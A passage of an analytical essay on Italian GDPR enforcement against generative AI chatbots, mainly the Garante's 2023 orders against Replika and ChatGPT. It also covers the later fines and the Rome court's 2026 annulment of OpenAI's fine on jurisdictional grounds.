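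In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding an Article 88c to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The article would let companies rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI unless another law required consent or the interests of the people concerned, especially children, outweighed the companies'. People would have an unconditional right to object. The Commission also proposed a limited exception for special categories of data that remain in a training set despite a company's efforts to keep them out. These changes would have strengthened OpenAI's and Luka's claims to legitimate interest, but both companies would still have had to choose a lawful basis in time and tell people what it was.

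## Was Replika the precedent and the first test?

A precedent can be a ruling that binds later decisions, a template that the same authority reuses, or a signal to companies and other regulators. Neither 2023 order was the first kind, because a Garante order binds only the company that receives it. No court or foreign authority had to follow either order, and the Garante remained free to treat OpenAI differently from Luka. Both orders were also provisional, and the Garante issued them before it had properly investigated either company.

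The evidence that the Replika order was a template for the ChatGPT order is good but circumstantial. The Garante did not mention Replika in the ChatGPT order, and no member of its board seems to have publicly linked the two. La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana, an Italian news site, covered the ChatGPT block first in its report on the Garante's annual review of 2023, then added that the authority had stopped Replika too. Inferring a link is fairly safe because the two texts match closely and were issued only eight weeks apart. Whoever drafted the ChatGPT order almost certainly had the Replika order to hand.

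### An older model: TikTok

Some of what the Garante reused in March 2023 predated the Replika order. In Il Foglio on 1 April 2023, Scudiero compared the ChatGPT order with the Garante's block on TikTok in early 2021 and did not mention Replika. The Garante lifted the TikTok block only after the company promised stronger age checks. The Garante said in its press release of 3 February 2021 that TikTok would also consider using artificial intelligence to identify children under 13. Luka and OpenAI later went through much the same sequence.

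Two English lawyers, Hardy and Allnutt (2023), had already placed the Replika order in this tradition in *Replika, a ‘virtual friendship’ AI chatbot, receives GDPR ban and threatened fine*, a note for the law firm DAC Beachcroft dated 23 March. They observed that the Italian regulator had been at the forefront of challenging how technology companies handle children's data.

The TikTok case is a good model for the age ground and for the way both services came back. But Scudiero described that dispute as one about age checks and did not mention lawful basis, and TikTok was not a chatbot whose own replies might harm a child. The Replika order is closer on both points, although the Garante's argument about lawful basis changed a good deal between February and March.

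### Did ChatGPT become the model for Replika?

On 11 April 2023 the Garante set its conditions for ChatGPT's return, and on 22 June it set those for Replika's, so the ChatGPT case could also have influenced the earlier Replika case. Both sets of conditions include an age gate and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

The age gate in the Garante's June conditions for Replika probably came from Luka's own proposals rather than from the ChatGPT case. On 3 March, Luka promised software to recognise minors from their conversations. In its letter of 31 March, eleven days before the Garante set OpenAI's conditions, it described an age gate on every registration page and a cooling-off period for minors who had been refused. All three measures appear in the June conditions, as Garante Privacy lists them, so the Garante seems largely to have turned Luka's offers into requirements. The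 ChatGPT case more plausibly influenced the right to object and the Garante's later questions about model training.

### Who called Replika the first test?

Before 30 March 2023, nobody seems to have explicitly called the Replika order the first test of the GDPR against generative AI. Agence France-Presse came closest when it wrote that the Italian decision suggested the GDPR could be "a potent foe for the latest generation of chatbots". Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, printed the story on 13 February, and the South China Morning Post ran it under a headline about a "looming battle over AI rules".

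The experts AFP interviewed were more cautious. Dennis Hillemann, a German lawyer, expected "high tension between the GDPR and generative AI models", but only "at some point". Bertrand Pailhes, who ran the AI team at the CNIL, France's data protection authority, did not think generative AI was necessarily a huge risk. His colleagues were already looking at how AI models used personal data.

Hardy and Allnutt made the narrower claim on 23 March that the Garante was the first authority to take formal action over the Replika app. They added that no other European authority, nor the UK's, had followed. They mentioned ChatGPT only as part of a general rise in AI tools that children could use.

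After 30 March, commentators mostly treated the ChatGPT case as the first. Scudiero called the ChatGPT order the first of its kind. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described OpenAI's penalty as the first generative AI fine under the GDPR, which was correct, since the Garante did not fine Luka until the following spring. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, more cautiously called the OpenAI case "one of the first enforcement initiatives" against a generative AI system. Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), a notice from a law firm that acted for OpenAI, used similar wording.

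Judged by date alone, the Replika order has a better claim than the ChatGPT ban to be the first test of generative AI under the GDPR. The Garante later described Replika as a generative AI system, and no earlier GDPR order against such a chatbot has come to light. But it was a rather mild test, because in February the Garante did not raise against Luka two of the hardest questions that generative AI poses for data protection law: whether a company may train a model on personal data from the public web, and what it must do when the model makes false statements about real people. It raised both against OpenAI. The Garante could have made most of the Replika order's points against a dating app with a vague privacy policy and no age check. The main exception is the complaint about unsuitable replies, because Replika's software generated them.

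### The signal to others

The Replika order was a weak signal. OpenAI had eight weeks to react, and in that time it revised ChatGPT's terms and privacy policy but still did not ask users their age.

The ChatGPT order had far more effect on other authorities than the Replika order did. Investigations followed in Spain, Poland, France and several German states, according to the law professor Theodore Christakis in *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026). In April 2023 the EDPB set up a task force to coordinate them. The Polish case began when a security researcher complained that ChatGPT had invented details of his life, a problem the Garante had raised against OpenAI but not against Replika's developer.

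In January 2025 three American campaign groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission to act against Replika, according to a retrospective on the website of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They alleged that the app's marketing was deceptive and that its design fostered emotional dependence. These allegations are close to the Garante's concern about fragile users, but the groups relied on consumer protection law, and there is no indication in the article that they took the idea from Italy.

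The Garante kept using temporary limitations. In 2025 it imposed one on DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, and Christakis described that ban as still in force in March 2026. He attributed it to a failure to engage with the GDPR's requirements, whereas Luka and OpenAI had both negotiated their return to Italy. According to Garante Privacy's review of 2025, the authority also used the power that year against a British Virgin Islands company that runs Clothoff, an app for generating fake nude images of real people. The people most at risk from Clothoff are those in the pictures, who may never have used it, so the case is more like the ChatGPT order, which covered non-users, than the Replika order.

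### Two fines

On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites. As well as faulting the company on age checks, lawful basis and transparency, it found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the data breach of 20 March 2023 and had not run the earlier media campaign as ordered. On 10 April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million.

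Christakis had questioned the size of OpenAI's fine when the Garante announced it. The fine was not far below the €20 million penalty for Clearview AI, a company notorious for mass biometric surveillance. He had much less doubt about the breaches, and wrote that ChatGPT's launch in Europe showed a clear disregard for basic data protection requirements.

OpenAI went to court in Rome. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount, which it did in May. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the decision.

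### Why the court annulled OpenAI's fine

The case turned on the order of a few events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI forms its Irish company, OpenAI Ireland |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante issues the ChatGPT order |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante opens formal proceedings against OpenAI |
| 15 February 2024 | The Irish authority notifies OpenAI that it recognises OpenAI Ireland as the company's EU establishment |
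| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI |

The GDPR does not explicitly cover a company that gains a main establishment in the EU while a case against it is pending. The judge, Damiana Colla, therefore relied on a July 2019 EDPB opinion. Under that opinion, the company benefits from the one-stop-shop once it has the establishment, and the authority handling the case must transfer it to the new lead authority. Jurisdiction becomes fixed only when an authority adopts a final decision. The Garante had not adopted one by 15 February 2024, so the Tribunale di Roma held that the Garante should have sent the case to Ireland.

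The Garante had passed part of the case to the Irish authority. It sent the breaches that were still continuing and kept those that were already complete, such as OpenAI's failure to identify a lawful basis before launch. It argued that the EDPB's opinion concerned only continuing breaches. Jurisdiction over completed breaches, it said, should depend on the position at the time of the breach, when OpenAI had no EU establishment.

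The judge rejected this for several reasons:

- According to the opinion, the issue arises "mainly" with continuing breaches, which implies that it can arise with completed ones too.
- Whether a breach is complete is part of the merits, and a court should not have to examine the merits to find out whether the authority had jurisdiction.
- Splitting a case by type of breach could leave several authorities handling overlapping parts of it.
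- The law had not changed during the proceedings. Only the facts had, and the opinion provided for that change.

She also noted that other European authorities had handed their OpenAI cases to Ireland. The GDPR lets a national authority act alone in some situations, such as when a case is purely local, it needs urgent provisional measures, or the lead authority declines it. The judge found that none of these applied.

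She accepted OpenAI's first ground of appeal, so she did not rule on the other nine, including those on age checks and lawful basis. She left each side to bear its own costs, partly because the issue was new.

The judgment annuls only the November 2024 decision. The judge accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its formal proceedings in January 2024, before the Irish recognition. Her reasoning therefore casts no doubt on the Garante's jurisdiction over OpenAI in March 2023. OpenAI Ireland was newly created by then, but the judge treated its recognition as the relevant date.

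### Has anyone the power to act now?

The sharpest criticism of the judgment is that it may leave no authority able to punish OpenAI's conduct at launch. *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), by Christakis and the Italian lawyer Giulio Monga, argues that a lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country. OpenAI had no recognised establishment in Ireland when it launched ChatGPT, and the court did not explain how the Irish authority could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had one. The clearest example is the failure to report the data breach. PPC Land (2026), a digital marketing news site, pointed out that the 72-hour reporting deadline passed before OpenAI had formed its Irish company.

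Christakis and Monga used DeepSeek to show how the Rome court's reasoning might affect other cases. About a dozen European authorities are investigating the company, which has no EU establishment. Under that reasoning, every pending case would fail if DeepSeek gained recognition of an EU establishment a month before the first fine. They suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may need to decide the question.

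They are a little unfair to the judge when they write that she erased the distinction between completed and continuing breaches without examining it. She did not classify each breach, but she gave reasons for thinking the classification should not matter. Her weakest reason is her reading of "mainly", because the word allows for completed breaches without settling who should handle them. The EDPB's ChatGPT task force seemed closer to the Garante's view in May 2024. In a footnote that Christakis quotes, it referred specifically to continuing breaches when it wrote that authorities should transfer pending cases.

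However, the 2019 opinion refers to "any" pending proceeding, which could well include one about past conduct. ADVANT Nctm says the Irish authority will "presumably" take up the breaches the Garante alleged. An enforcement gap is a serious possibility, but it will occur only if the Irish authority declines the case or a court stops it from acting.

It is unclear whether the Garante appealed. In March 2026 it would not say, because the court had not yet published its reasons. The court published them on 28 May. In June, PPC Land reported that the Garante might still go to the Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court, and ADVANT Nctm wrote that the Italian chapter was closed "for now".

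### Luka's Dutch office

Luka had tried a similar argument much earlier, in a letter to the Garante dated 8 May 2023. The company said that employees in the Netherlands, including numerous decision-makers, helped decide how it processed personal data worldwide. That would have made the Dutch authority responsible for the case.

The Garante rejected the claim as unproven. Luka had not named the Dutch company or supplied any document, such as a registration certificate, so the Garante could not check the claim with its Dutch counterpart. None of Replika's privacy policies or terms of service mentioned the Netherlands. Luka also weakened its own case by arguing in the same letter, according to the Garante, that the GDPR's rule for companies established in the EU did not apply to it and that it therefore was not transferring data out of the EU.

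Because Luka had no establishment in the EU, the Garante had to show that the company offered Replika to people there. Its evidence was Luka's statement that it had blocked access from Italy after the February order. The statement proves that people in Italy could use the app, but it is weaker evidence that Luka meant to offer it to them, which the EDPB's guidelines require.

Luka's court challenge was still pending in May 2026, according to a note on the Garante's website. The Rome judgment helps Luka only if the company can prove it had a genuine main establishment in the Netherlands before April 2025. OpenAI could point to formal recognition by the Irish authority, and Luka does not appear to have anything comparable. One judge's decision in OpenAI's case also does not bind the court that hears Luka's.

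### One fine, no survivors?

The day after the Rome judgment, Christakis summed up Europe's record on generative AI as "One Fine, Zero Survivors", which leaves out Luka. He was writing mainly about ChatGPT's launch period, from November 2022 to March 2023, on which no other authority had issued a final decision. But he also wrote that Europe's response to the arrival of generative AI had produced a single enforcement decision. The Garante's decision on Luka also fits that broader description, because it concerned a generative AI chatbot as it stood on 2 February 2023, within the same months. That makes two fines, and Luka's still stood when Christakis wrote.

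A third followed in July 2026, when the Garante fined Character Technologies, the US company behind Character.AI, €158,000. The service lets users, including minors, create virtual characters and chat with them. The Italian news agency Radiocor reported that the Garante had found problems with the company's protection of minors and its age checks. Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* (2026) lists a breach of Article 27, which requires companies without an EU establishment to appoint a representative there, so Character Technologies presumably could not use OpenAI's argument. It lists no breach of Article 6, on lawful basis.

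Christakis thought the 2023 ChatGPT order had achieved more than the fine. He wrote that within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced age verification. This is broadly right but slightly overstated, since ChatGPT's users could already opt out and the first age check was only an age gate. He also thought that pressure from regulators had helped push OpenAI to set up in Europe. The Italian order may have hastened the recognition of OpenAI Ireland, but it cannot explain the company's creation, which came six days before the order.

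He found a similar pattern in Ireland, where the authority got two companies to change their practices without fining them. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts, and it resumed nearly a year later with better notices and easier ways to object. In August 2024 the authority went to the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train its chatbot, Grok, and X gave up the practice for good.

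The Replika order changed the product too, apparently beyond Italy. Replika was still blocked in Italy when Luka reported its limit on sexual conversations to the Garante, so the new users the limit affected at that point must have been elsewhere.
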